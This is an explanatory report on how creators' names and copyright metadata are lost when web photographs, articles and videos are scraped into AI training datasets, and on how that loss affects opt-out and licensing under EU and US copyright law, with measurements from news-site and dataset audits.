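# Missing authorship metadata in web-scraped data and its effect on consent and opt-out schemes

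## What authorship metadata is and why permission depends on it

AI developers train models on very large collections of text, images, sound and video. Much of this material comes from the public web, and a large share of it is copyrighted. A photographer or novelist who wants to allow or refuse this use needs a way to connect their work to the developer's copies. Authorship metadata, which is machine-readable information attached to a work or its web page that identifies its creator or rights holder, can provide that connection. US copyright law has a similar category, "copyright management information", which also includes titles and terms of use. On the web, such information is often missing or unreliable, which weakens every scheme for respecting creators' wishes.

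### How web pages become training data

Web scraping is the automated copying of pages and files from websites. A program called a crawler starts with a list of web addresses, requests each page, saves a copy and adds the links on that page to its list. Some developers run their own crawlers, while many others start with the archives of Common Crawl, a US non-profit that has released free copies of large parts of the web for well over a decade.

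Dataset builders then filter this raw material. For text, they typically strip out menus, adverts and page code, discard pages that are in unwanted languages or of poor quality, delete duplicates, and store what remains as plain passages, usually with the web address and crawl date. For images, they often keep only the picture's address and the short description in the page's code. LAION-5B, an image dataset from 2022, consists of about 5.85 billion such pairs, and anyone who wants the pictures has to download them from the original sites.

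Training a model does not require authors' names. A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of a passage, and an image generator learns by relating pictures to their descriptions. Dropping the names has little or no effect on the model's quality, so few people who handle the data have a technical reason to keep them, and many names are lost during collection.

### Where authorship information sits

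Information about who made a work is usually inside the file, on the page around it, in an outside catalogue, or in the web address.

Embedded fields are stored inside the file. Digital cameras write Exif data into each photograph, mainly the time, exposure and camera model, with optional fields for an artist and a copyright notice. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, defines further fields for creator, credit line and rights, which picture agencies routinely fill in. XMP, a format designed by Adobe, is a general container for such fields and works in PDFs and video as well as images.

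The familiar form of authorship metadata is the byline shown on the page. Many sites repeat it in the page's code, in a tag that software can read directly. If the name appears only as ordinary text, a program has to guess which words are the name and whether it belongs to the article's writer or to the photographer of the picture beside it.

Catalogues rely on identifiers. An ISBN identifies an edition of a book, an ISRC identifies a sound recording, and an ISNI identifies the public identity of a person or organisation. Anyone with the number can look up the other catalogue details. But an ISRC identifies one recording of a song, not the songwriter, and a paperback has a different ISBN from the hardback. People also tend to leave these numbers out when they copy a work. For example, a chapter pasted into a forum seldom includes the book's ISBN.

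For much scraped text, the web address is the only remaining clue to who wrote it. A newspaper's web address narrows the search to one publisher. An address on a large social platform leads to the company that runs the platform and sometimes to an account name.

### Five parties to one photograph

The person who made a work and the person who can give permission to use it may be different, and an ordinary photograph can involve five parties. Suppose a freelance photographer takes a portrait of a chess champion for a magazine, then sells the copyright to a picture agency, as most countries allow. A fan scans the magazine page and posts the scan on an image-sharing site, where a crawler finds it.

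| Role | In this example | What this party controls |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The photographer | In many countries a right to credit, but no longer the right to license copies |
| Rightsholder | The picture agency | Permission to copy the photograph |
| Uploader | The fan | Whether this scan stays online |
| Host | The company that runs the site | Crawlers' access to the site as a whole |
| Person depicted | The chess champion | Possible privacy or publicity claims, but no copyright |

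Suppose a fan posts a photograph online after the photographer has transferred the copyright to an agency. The dataset entry holds the image's URL, which identifies the host, and perhaps a caption written by the fan. A developer who checks the site's rules for crawlers learns only the preferences of the host, which owns no rights in the picture. The entry doesn't name the agency, which alone can license or refuse the copying. Even if the entry correctly named the photographer, the photographer could no longer grant permission. Authors and copyright owners are often different in other fields too. Newspapers commonly own what their staff write, and many academic journals take over the copyright in the articles they publish.

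### Four ways for authorship to be missing

Often nobody recorded who the author was. A phone photograph normally carries a time and a model number but no name, and most comments, reviews and product descriptions go online without a legal name. In other cases a later step removed the record, as when a platform re-saves each upload without its embedded metadata.

Authorship metadata can also be wrong. Publishing software may fill the author tag with "admin" or the name of the editor who posted the piece. A camera may record its previous owner's name on every picture, and a site that reposts other people's articles may credit itself. Other records can be correct but impossible to check, such as a pseudonym on a fan-fiction site or an uploader's tick in a box marked "my own work".

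Counting empty author fields includes both works whose authorship nobody recorded and works whose record someone removed, but does not distinguish between them. It misses wrong names and names that cannot be checked, because those fields are filled in. A wrong name can be worse than a blank when a developer needs permission. With a blank, the developer knows there is nobody to ask, but a developer who finds the reposter's name may get the reposter's agreement and still not have permission.

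These problems also need different remedies. If platforms preserved embedded metadata fields, they would stop removing names, but they could not restore a name that nobody had recorded. Identity checks would make some unverifiable authorship claims reliable, but would disadvantage people who had good reasons to publish anonymously.

### Three links that permission needs

Any permission scheme has to connect a person to a work, the work to all its copies, and each copy to an entry in the dataset. In the chess example, the agency must first show that it owns the portrait. Someone must then establish that the original file, the cropped version on a news site and the fan's scan all show the same portrait, and find out which of them the developer collected. If any of these steps fails, the agency's wishes cannot be applied to the training data.

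A current European case turned partly on the last step. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google, alleging among other things that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles. The Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the EU, which receives independent advice from an Advocate General before it rules. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had used the company's articles for training. Like Company knew which articles were its own and where it had published them, but had no proof of what went into the model.

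EU law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the summaries should list the top 10% of the domains that a developer scraped, with a shorter list for small firms. A publisher can learn from such a list that a crawler visited its site, but not which articles the developer kept or whether copies came from other sites.

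No public list links people to all their works in the way a land registry links owners to plots. Copyright arises when someone creates a work, with no need to register it. The Berne Convention, the 1886 treaty that still governs copyright in most of the world, forbids its members to make the protection of foreign works depend on formalities. The US Copyright Office keeps a register, and owners of US works must apply to it before they can sue, but the copyright exists either way and most people who post online never apply. The treaty also limits the registries that governments can build now. The European Commission is studying one in which rightsholders could record objections to AI training, and it has said that any such solution must not circumvent the EU's Berne obligations.

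### Opt-in, opt-out and licence

An opt-in rule bars anyone from using a work for training until the rightsholder agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until the rightsholder objects. A licence is the permission itself, usually a contract with terms and often a price. It can follow either rule, since a publisher that has opted out may then sell access to the developers it excluded. Some licences are open to everybody, and the best known are those of Creative Commons. Most of these require users to credit the author, which nobody can do once the author's name is missing.

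Missing authorship data burdens developers under opt-in rules and rightsholders under opt-out rules, because the two kinds of rule treat silence from a rightsholder in opposite ways. If a developer cannot identify a work's rightsholder, an opt-in rule keeps the work out of the dataset, and the developer loses the use of it. An opt-out rule lets the work in unless the rightsholder objects, and an objection has no practical effect if it never becomes attached to the copy in question.

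### The opt-out rule in the European Union

The EU's 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market sets up an opt-out scheme for text and data mining, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information. Article 4 permits copying lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless rightsholders have expressly reserved their rights in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for content online (Article 4(3)). Developers need the rightsholder's authorisation to mine a reserved work, as the European Commission confirmed in its reply to Parliament. Rightsholders cannot opt out of a separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

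Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with these reservations. A voluntary Code of Practice, quoted in the think tank Open Future's response to a Commission survey, *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), adds practical detail. Signatories promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. They also promise to follow other machine-readable protocols once standards bodies adopt them or an EU-level process agrees on them, and the Code mentions both "location-based" and "asset-based" metadata. A robots.txt rule is a site-level signal because it attaches to a web address, while a label inside a file or an entry in a registry is a work-level signal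 because it attaches to the work itself.

The directive gives rightsholders the right to object, but only the host can edit robots.txt. The picture agency can reserve its rights on its own website, but it doesn't control the site where the fan posted the scan. Whether the agency's reservation also covers copies elsewhere depends on the scope of Article 4(3), and the Commission's position is that the Court of Justice ultimately decides the meaning and scope of a reservation.

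The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet ruled on how Article 4 applies to AI training. Its press release on the Like Company case (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026) summarises Szpunar's opinion of 3 November. Szpunar advised the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, but added, for completeness, that the exception generally permits training large language models on protected works. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate, and Szpunar warned that some of its views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the Court agrees that the exception permits training, a rightsholder whose work is openly available online will have few ways to refuse training in the EU other than the reservation.

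### Fair use in the United States

No US federal statute requires developers to honour an opt-out from training. Judges instead decide case by case whether the training is fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement. They weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. An author's objection is not one of them, and the Supreme Court remarked in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that a refusal of permission does not weigh against fair use. Developers also have no general duty to search for the author before using a work.

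The rulings so far are narrow. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Another judge in the same district ruled for Meta that month in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both decisions were tied to the evidence in their own cases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not.

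The first appellate ruling, by contrast, went against Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research company that had trained a search system on material derived from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that copyright protected 2,243 Westlaw headnotes (short summaries of points of law) and that training a competing product on them was not fair use, as *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. The decision's reach is unclear. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending suits almost at once.

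The largest of those suits is in New York, where publishers suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US government has sided with the developers on the main point, telling the court that training on copyrighted texts should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, considered the question unsettled across the US courts as of 5 November.

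Missing authorship data matters to the market factor in the New York case because a developer that could have bought a licence may have harmed a real market by not doing so. The law professor Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, answers that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. They may both be right about different material. A news publisher with an archive and a legal department can sign a contract, but a developer cannot buy a licence for an unsigned forum post whose author it cannot find.

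## How authorship information is lost on the way into a dataset

A picture usually loses its maker's name early, when a website or platform re-saves the file. An article generally keeps its byline until a dataset builder extracts the text.

### A photograph loses its fields

News sites shrink photographs so that they load quickly, and the software that does this usually discards the metadata fields that identify the photographer. Readers may still see a credit on the page, but the image file no longer contains it. Secretan's *Who kills our metadata?* follows pictures of fighters in training that the French photographer Olivier Jobard prepared in South Sudan in October 2017. Jobard's editing software wrote the photographer's name, agency and copyright notice into every file, and Jobard added descriptions and keywords by hand. The agency passed the pictures to publishers with these fields intact.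 When Secretan asked news sites' IT directors about discarding the fields, they agreed that there was hardly any technical reason for it. The New York Times cited confidentiality, to protect the journalist.

Image-processing software and content delivery networks (CDNs) can remove metadata as well as the publisher's own systems, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), which describes a monthly crawl of news sites. A CDN is a network of servers that keeps copies of a site's files close to its readers, and many CDNs resize pictures automatically. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a CDN stripped a picture's metadata or the publisher never embedded any. However, IPTC's *CDN analysis* suggests that CDNs are not the main cause. Only 7.4% of pictures served through Cloudflare and 4.8% of those served through Fastly had any IPTC field, but the share was still only 12.8% for pictures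 served without a CDN, so most of those had lost their fields elsewhere or never had them. Only about 7% of the pictures had a creator listed, according to IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*.

Newsrooms can restore missing credit data. In a 2019 survey by the image-tracking company Imatag, none of USA Today's pictures carried credit data, but 95% of those that IPTC sampled in September 2026 did. IPTC checks only the main photograph of each article, which makes publishers' results look better. Imatag's sample included those photographs too, so the improvement at USA Today is real. At The Washington Post, the share of pictures with credit data fell from 31% to zero.

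### What platforms do to an upload

Suppose a reader saves one of Jobard's pictures from a news site and posts it on a social network. By then, the copy has already lost its metadata fields. If Jobard had uploaded the original, it might have lost most of them too.

IPTC has tested whether sites keep photo metadata by uploading pictures with known values and inspecting what came back. Its 2013 round found that Facebook, Twitter and Flickr deleted identifying data, according to infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013). The next round covered 15 sites, and ten of them removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures (IPTC, 2016). Only Behance, a portfolio site for designers, got good marks. Some sites kept the fields unless they resized the picture. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, thought the sites' quality checkers might not have noticed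 this.

The third round, IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), found mixed results. Behance still kept the fields, and Flickr let users download the original file. The free-picture sites Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay stripped everything. Facebook kept a few rights fields in the older formats and dropped all XMP data. Flickr also displayed the account owner's name in place of the embedded creator's, which credits the wrong person when someone reposts another photographer's picture.

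Content Credentials is a signed label inside a file that describes how the file was made. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one AI-generated video to eight platforms, and none kept the label. The test used only one clip, and the label concerned AI generation, not authorship, but a creator's name in the same label would also have been lost.

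Platforms can read embedded data when they choose to. IPTC (2026) noted that when the online publication Indicator tested how platforms label AI-generated material in March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. Instagram appeared to read an IPTC field for the same purpose, and reading the creator field would be no harder.

### Why the image address rarely leads to the publisher

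A dataset builder now finds the reposted picture in Common Crawl's archive. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes how CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, was built. On each archived page, the builder's software looks for image tags, the pieces of code that tell a browser to show a picture. From each tag it takes the picture's address and the alt text, a short description intended mainly for people who use screen readers. It ignores everything else on the page, including any credit line under the picture and any link to the photographer's profile.

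The dataset builder also discards each page's address, even though the archive records it for every page it holds.

The address of the picture file is a poor substitute, because the file is often on a different server from the page. Websites rent storage from cloud companies and use CDNs to deliver large files, so their image tags point to the cloud company's or the CDN's domain. A picture on Pinterest, for example, has an address at pinimg.com. Thousands of unrelated businesses rent storage from Amazon, so their pictures have addresses at amazonaws.com, and a developer cannot learn from Amazon's terms of service what the photographer, or even the website, wanted. Among the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures in one English-language part of CommonPool, Lee and colleagues found that CDNs accounted for 27.1% of the pictures and website hosting services for another 18.6%.

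As with LAION-5B, users of CommonPool have to download the pictures themselves. When Lee and colleagues tried this, 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pictures in the smallest version were still available, and an address that still works may lead to a different picture from the one the caption describes. This download is the last chance to read any of a photographer's embedded fields that survived the earlier steps.

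Lee and colleagues recommend that builders publish the page address too. This would add one line of text per picture and would help most with pictures on their publishers' own sites. For Jobard's reposted picture, the address would lead to a stranger's post.

### An article loses its byline

Suppose a local newspaper publishes a report on its website and a news aggregator copies it in full. The newspaper's page names the reporter under the headline and in its code, and has a copyright notice at the bottom. Common Crawl saves the newspaper's page with all of this.

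Common Crawl also offers a plain-text version of each page, which omits the code and with it the author tag. Google researchers used this version to build C4, a well-known training corpus from 2019. To remove menus and buttons, they kept only lines that ended in a full stop or other closing punctuation. Lines such as "By Jane Smith" and "© 2019 Example Media Group" fail this test, though the copyright notice would pass if it ended with "All rights reserved." Another rule deleted every line that mentioned "terms of use", which removed many publishers' references to their own conditions.

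FineWeb, a much larger corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, starts from the full page. Its builders used Trafilatura, a program that tries to identify the article on a page and discards the rest. It generally removes footers, but it may keep or remove a byline, which sits between the page's header and the story. Trafilatura can also return the author's name as a separate value, but FineWeb has no field for it.

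The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, built the web portion of its Dolma corpus with a pipeline that deletes repeated paragraphs. A newspaper prints the same copyright notice on every page, so the pipeline treats the notice as a duplicate.

| Corpus | What each record contains | Route back to the author |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Text, web address, time of crawl | The website, or the archived page |
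| FineWeb | Text, record ID, crawl name, web address, date, path to the archive file, language and its score, length | The website, or the archived page |
| Dolma | ID, text, name of the source collection, date of creation, date added, optional extra data | Depends on the source |

None of the three has a standard field for an author. But the loss is easier to reverse than it is for pictures, because a web address and a crawl date are enough to find the archived page with its byline. An auditor could do this for a sample of C4 or FineWeb records, and a developer could do it for all of them at some expense.

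Looking up the page works only if the address is the right one, and deduplication can leave the wrong one. Builders remove repeated text because it wastes computing time and makes models memorise passages. C4's builders kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. FineWeb's builders grouped near-identical pages within each crawl and kept one page per group. Neither rule gives priority to the original. If the aggregator's copy is kept, the record has the aggregator's web address instead of the newspaper's, although the text is still the newspaper reporter's. An article may also enter the archive only as a copy, for instance if the newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler and the aggregator doesn't.

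### Sound and video

Platforms rebuild uploaded video completely. *Getting to the source*, published by Magnet Forensics, a company that sells software to investigators, objects to the usual word "stripped" because of this. YouTube creates a new file from the upload's pixels, makes a smaller one from that for streaming, and discards the upload. Someone who downloads the video gets this smaller file, which never contained the original metadata fields.

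Only the account that posted the video remains. Google's AudioSet, a collection of ten-second sound clips, identifies each clip only by its YouTube video ID and its start and end times. YouTube-Commons, which contains transcripts of about two million openly licensed videos, also gives each video's title, channel and licence.

A channel name can be misleading, because a recording often has several makers. Suppose a parent films a school concert at which a pupil plays a piece by a living composer, and posts it under a Creative Commons licence. A dataset would list the parent's channel and the licence, but not the pupil or the composer. The parent cannot license the composer's rights in the music. Recorded talks have the same problem, since the channel usually belongs to the conference or podcast while the words are a guest's.

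### The US rule against removing copyright information

In the US, section 1202(b) of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to "intentionally remove or alter" copyright management information, such as an author's name, without authority, or to distribute copies of a work knowing that someone has done so. The person must also know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that this will cause, help or hide an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. Unlike in an ordinary infringement suit, claimants don't need to have registered their works, which helps online publishers because few register their daily articles.

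The knowledge requirement protects most of the careless re-saving described above from liability. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software dropped the metadata from their pictures of houses for sale. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the company because the photographers could not show that it knew or should have known that losing the metadata would lead to infringement.

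One of the two arguments claimants have tried against AI developers concerns what a model produces. In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers complained that Copilot, a coding assistant, could reproduce their open-source code almost word for word without the author's name, which most such licences require. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for the court that the programmers had standing to sue, meaning a real enough injury, but that Copilot creates a new work that never had a name on it, rather than removing the name from an existing copy. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the court's refusal to turn a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

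The other argument is that the developer removed the names while preparing the training data. The Ninth Circuit did not decide this, because the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Anthropic nevertheless cited the ruling a day later in its defence against music publishers, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) records. The judge had scheduled a hearing on both sides' motions for summary judgment for 21 October. The ruling may help Anthropic less than it hopes, because a text extractor starts from a copy of a page with the name on it, which makes it harder to argue that there was never anything to remove.

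News publishers have made the training-data argument in New York courts. Some of their evidence comes from OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which named Dragnet and Newspaper as the programs that extracted the text of web pages for training. OpenAI first responded that a missing byline in a private dataset injures nobody. Judge Colleen McMahon accepted this in November 2024 and dismissed the suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet. Three months later Judge Jed Rakoff allowed a nearly identical claim by The Intercept, reasoning that the harm was of the same kind as ordinary copyright infringement (Loeb & Loeb, *Intercept Media, Inc. v. Open AI, Inc*, 2025). He let only one claim against OpenAI proceed and dismissed the others against OpenAI and Microsoft (Law360, *Judge*, 2025). In December 2025 another New York judge let a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis proceed (Barry Sookman,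 2025).

The Second Circuit, the appeals court above all these judges, revived the Raw Story suit on 4 December 2026. It held that the publishers had plausibly shown an injury because extracting the text allegedly involved copying the articles without permission, according to Raw Story's (2026) own account of the ruling. Keller (2026) reported in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance* that OpenAI's lawyer could not explain at the March hearing whether the company's system duplicated articles while removing authorship information. The vote was 2–1, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm had the names stayed attached.

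The dissent has a point. The majority treats the copying as the injury, and the judges left open whether losing a name is an injury in itself. The ruling lets Raw Story return to court and amend its complaint, and it binds the trial judges handling the claims by The Intercept and Ziff Davis. The publishers must still prove that OpenAI removed the names intentionally and had reason to know that this would help or hide an infringement.

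Meta has defeated such a claim on the second of these conditions. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors alleged that Meta had deleted copyright notices from pirated books before training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria let the claim proceed in March 2025 because Meta might have done this to stop Llama from revealing what it was trained on. He dismissed the claim in June after ruling that the training was fair use, because training that infringed nothing left no infringement for the deletions to hide. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a 3D artist's suit against Meta over removed information also failed at first, though the judge allowed the artist to try again.

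Chhabria's reasoning does not bind the New York courts. If they adopt it, the claims over missing bylines will depend on whether training is fair use, a question still before them in the publishers' larger case against OpenAI.

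## How much web text, imagery and audio names its maker

Nobody has measured what share of the works in a large training dataset name their makers. Researchers have counted narrower things, such as filled-in creator fields, copyright signs and author tags, in the samples they could get. The figures for photographs are the most reliable, and they are low. On news sites, about one picture in fourteen has its creator's name embedded in the file. For text and sound there are only rough indications.

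### Photographs on news sites

Metawatch, which IPTC launched in October 2026 after several months of earlier runs, repeats the same count every month. For each news publisher on its list, the crawler looks for up to 20 articles from the past 30 days and downloads the lead photograph of each. It reads the files with ExifTool, a standard metadata program, and counts a field as present if it contains anything. IPTC also scores each picture out of 100, with 25 points each for the creator, copyright notice, caption and credit line.

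IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) covered 7,350 pictures from 477 of the 554 publishers on its list in its run of 1 November 2026. Only 9.9% of the pictures had any IPTC field, and the average score was 5.1. About 40 pictures (0.54%) had Content Credentials.

The breakdown by field for the 1 July crawl is based on 6,766 pictures, fewer than the 6,845 in the run list of IPTC's *Dataset* (2026).

| Field | Pictures | Share |
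|---|---|---|
| Creator | 479 | 7.1% |
| Credit line | 379 | 5.6% |
| Copyright notice | 351 | 5.2% |
| Web page with rights information | 108 | 1.6% |
| Licensor's web address | 80 | 1.2% |
| Whether data mining is allowed | 46 | 0.7% |

In that July crawl, 11.4% of pictures had at least one IPTC field, so around four in ten of those had no creator field. If the share with a creator field fell in proportion to the share with any IPTC field between July and November, about 6% of November's pictures had a creator field.

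Few publishers score near these averages. In November, 377 of the 477 scored zero, while the German newspaper taz had IPTC data in all 20 of its sampled pictures and scored 96.3. A publisher's pictures generally pass through the same software, which keeps or discards the fields for nearly all of them. The 7,350 pictures therefore provide much less information than 7,350 independent observations would, and small monthly changes mean little. The average score of the 21 US publishers fell from 18.1 in October to 12.9 in November, but a handful of sites may have caused the drop.

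Images on news sites probably include their makers' names more often than images elsewhere on the web, because picture agencies routinely fill in authorship metadata. A page's lead photograph is also the picture most likely to come from an agency. However, some sites serve different files to crawlers and to readers, and Metawatch cannot collect data from publishers that block it.

### Why 3% and 7% are not a trend

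The most quoted figure in this field is older. In May 2018 CEPIC, a trade association of picture agencies, publicised an Imatag study under the headline *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit or copyright metadata* (2018). The situation has not improved since, although Metawatch's figure is higher, at 7.1%.

Imatag's 3% was for the web in general. *IPTC Photo Metadata Crawler* (Quinn, 2019) reports a sample of over 40 million images that left out social media and image databases, but CEPIC described the analysis as covering hundreds of thousands of images, so the sample size is uncertain. Imatag's separate figure for news and magazine sites was 8%, based on more than 50,000 images from over 750 sites.

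The two studies also count different fields. For news sites, Imatag checked whether an image had any of five credit or copyright fields filled in, not including the creator field. Imatag would therefore count a picture marked "© Reuters" with no photographer, but not one that named only the photographer. Metawatch's 7.1% covers only the creator field.

IPTC has therefore rerun the Imatag test on its own pictures from September 2026:

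| News and magazine pictures | Imatag, 2018 | Metawatch, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No embedded metadata | 80% | 89.3% |
| Some metadata, but no credit or copyright | 12% | 3.0% |
| Credit or copyright present | 8% | 7.7% |

The share of images with a credit is about the same as eight years earlier. The true trend may be slightly downward, since Metawatch samples only lead photographs, which should raise the newer figure. The share with no metadata has risen by nine points. The middle row also corrects a common misreading of the 2018 study. Secretan wrote that the pictures outside the 3% had been stripped of all metadata, but by Quinn's account 85% of web images had none, which leaves about 12% with something other than copyright information.

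GDELT (2016), a project that monitors the world's news, extracted the embedded metadata from 1.35 million news images over two days in October 2016. About 10% had metadata that a person had entered, most often a caption (4.6%).

A comparison with IPTC's 2019 prototype, which checked 200 news feeds in 35 countries, looks more encouraging. In the 30 countries that Metawatch still covers, the average share of pictures with any IPTC field has risen from 4.2% to 10.2%. But the prototype reported exactly zero for the Netherlands, Norway, Ireland, Finland and Switzerland, which IPTC attributes to the tool's blind spots. Over four runs in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

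### Notices and watermarks in a training dataset

News photographs are a small part of what developers collect. Lee and colleagues' audit of CommonPool, a widely downloaded training dataset, is more relevant. They looked for copyright notices in the caption, the text visible in the picture, and the copyright field of the embedded Exif data. They used text-recognition software to extract the visible text, then searched it and the captions for patterns such as "©", "copr." and the names of Creative Commons licences.

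The authors worked on the two smallest of CommonPool's four versions, which have 12.8 million and 128 million entries. They kept entries with English captions, because the law on consent differs between countries, and then downloaded the pictures that were still online. For the 128-million version, this left 63.0 million entries with English captions and 47.7 million pictures.

| Where the notice was | 4.8 million pictures | 47.7 million pictures |
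|---|---|---|
| Caption | 10,585 (0.22%) | 98,555 (0.21%) |
| Text visible in the picture | 4,307 (0.09%) | 38,697 (0.08%) |
| Exif copyright field | 108,951 (2.27%) | 1.09 million (2.28%) |
| Any of the three | 123,096 (2.56%) | 1.22 million (2.55%) |

Few pictures have a notice in more than one of the three places. In the smaller set, the counts for each place add up to 123,843, which is 747 more than the number of pictures with any notice, so at most 747 pictures had a notice in more than one place. A developer who checked only captions would miss more than nine in ten of the pictures that have a notice.

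The paper's headline figure of 122 million is scaled up from the 128-million-entry version of CommonPool. The full CommonPool has 12.8 billion entries, 100 times as many, and 100 × 1.22 million is 122 million. Scaling up the smaller set gives nearly the same answer, since 1,000 × 123,096 is about 123 million.

The 122 million entries with a notice are all among the roughly 4.8 billion in CommonPool that have English captions and pictures still online. Nobody searched the rest of the 12.8 billion entries, so the 1% found by dividing 122 million by 12.8 billion is not the share of CommonPool that has a notice. If pictures with captions in other languages had notices at the same rate, the total would be about 250 million, but this is a guess.

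A notice also need not name anyone, since "© 2014" counts, as does a bare reference to a Creative Commons licence. Lee and colleagues did not check Exif's artist field or the IPTC fields that Metawatch reads, so they would have missed a picture that named only its photographer. The 2.55% is a reasonable estimate of the share of pictures with a visible or embedded copyright claim, but the share that name their maker could be somewhat higher or lower.

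Watermarks are more common. The authors looked through a random sample of 955 CommonPool pictures by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11.1%. A sample of this size leaves some uncertainty, which the usual formula puts at about two percentage points each way:

- standard error: √(0.111 × 0.889 ÷ 955) ≈ 0.010
- 95% interval: 0.111 ± 1.96 × 0.010, or about 9% to 13%

Across the full 12.8 billion entries, that would mean well over a billion watermarked pictures, at least at the time of collection. Many watermarks contain a brand, a web address or a photographer's name. People can read them easily, but software has much more trouble. Lee and colleagues tried four detectors, first on a standard test set, half of it watermarked, and then on their 955 pictures. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that have a watermark, and recall is the share of watermarked pictures that the detector flags.

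| Detector | Precision, standard test | Precision, CommonPool | Recall, CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 97.4% | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| MobileViTv2 | 90.4% | 11.0% | 74.5% |
| RolmOCR | 99.2% | 50.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 99.2% | 41.1% | 73.6% |

Some loss of precision is unavoidable when only one picture in nine has a watermark, because there are more clean pictures to mislabel, but this explains little of the drop. Gemma 3 wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the clean pictures in the standard test and about 13% of those from CommonPool. The paper attributes this to the text that ordinary web pictures often contain, such as a shop sign or a slogan, which the detectors mistake for a watermark.

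Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of watermark detection. RolmOCR had the highest accuracy on the CommonPool pictures, at 89.1%, but a program that always answered "no watermark" would have scored 88.9%.

LAION-5B's builders published a watermark score for every picture, which developers might use to filter out watermarked pictures. Lee and colleagues checked 1,308 LAION pictures by hand and found watermarks on 176. At the usual threshold, the scores flagged about half of these, but roughly two thirds of all the pictures flagged had no watermark.

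### What the host websites' rules add

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures. These domains supplied 2.1 million pictures in the smaller English set, a little under half. Of those pictures, 57.1% were on domains whose terms forbid scraping without mentioning AI, and another 3.2% were on domains that forbid both scraping and AI use. The paper's statement that 60% come from sites that prohibit scraping is based on these two groups. A third (33.4%) were on domains that limit use to personal, research or non-commercial purposes. Lee and colleagues could not assign a licence type to 46.9% of the pictures, mainly because the domain belonged to a storage or content-delivery company.

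The robots.txt results cover fewer pictures, because only 1.13 million came from sites with a file the authors could classify. The file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, for 578,498 of these pictures and barred it from the whole site for 93.1% of those, or nearly half of the 1.13 million. Common Crawl's own crawler, CCBot, was barred completely for 313,920 pictures, which is odd because the dataset was built from Common Crawl, an archive that obeys robots.txt. The authors suspect that the sites added the rule after Common Crawl had copied their pages. Google's image-search crawler was almost never barred completely.

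These rules affect few of the people who download CommonPool. The standard download software doesn't identify itself as any named crawler, so rules against GPTBot or CCBot don't apply to it. Only 3.9% of the pictures covered by a rule for all crawlers were on sites that blocked crawling entirely.

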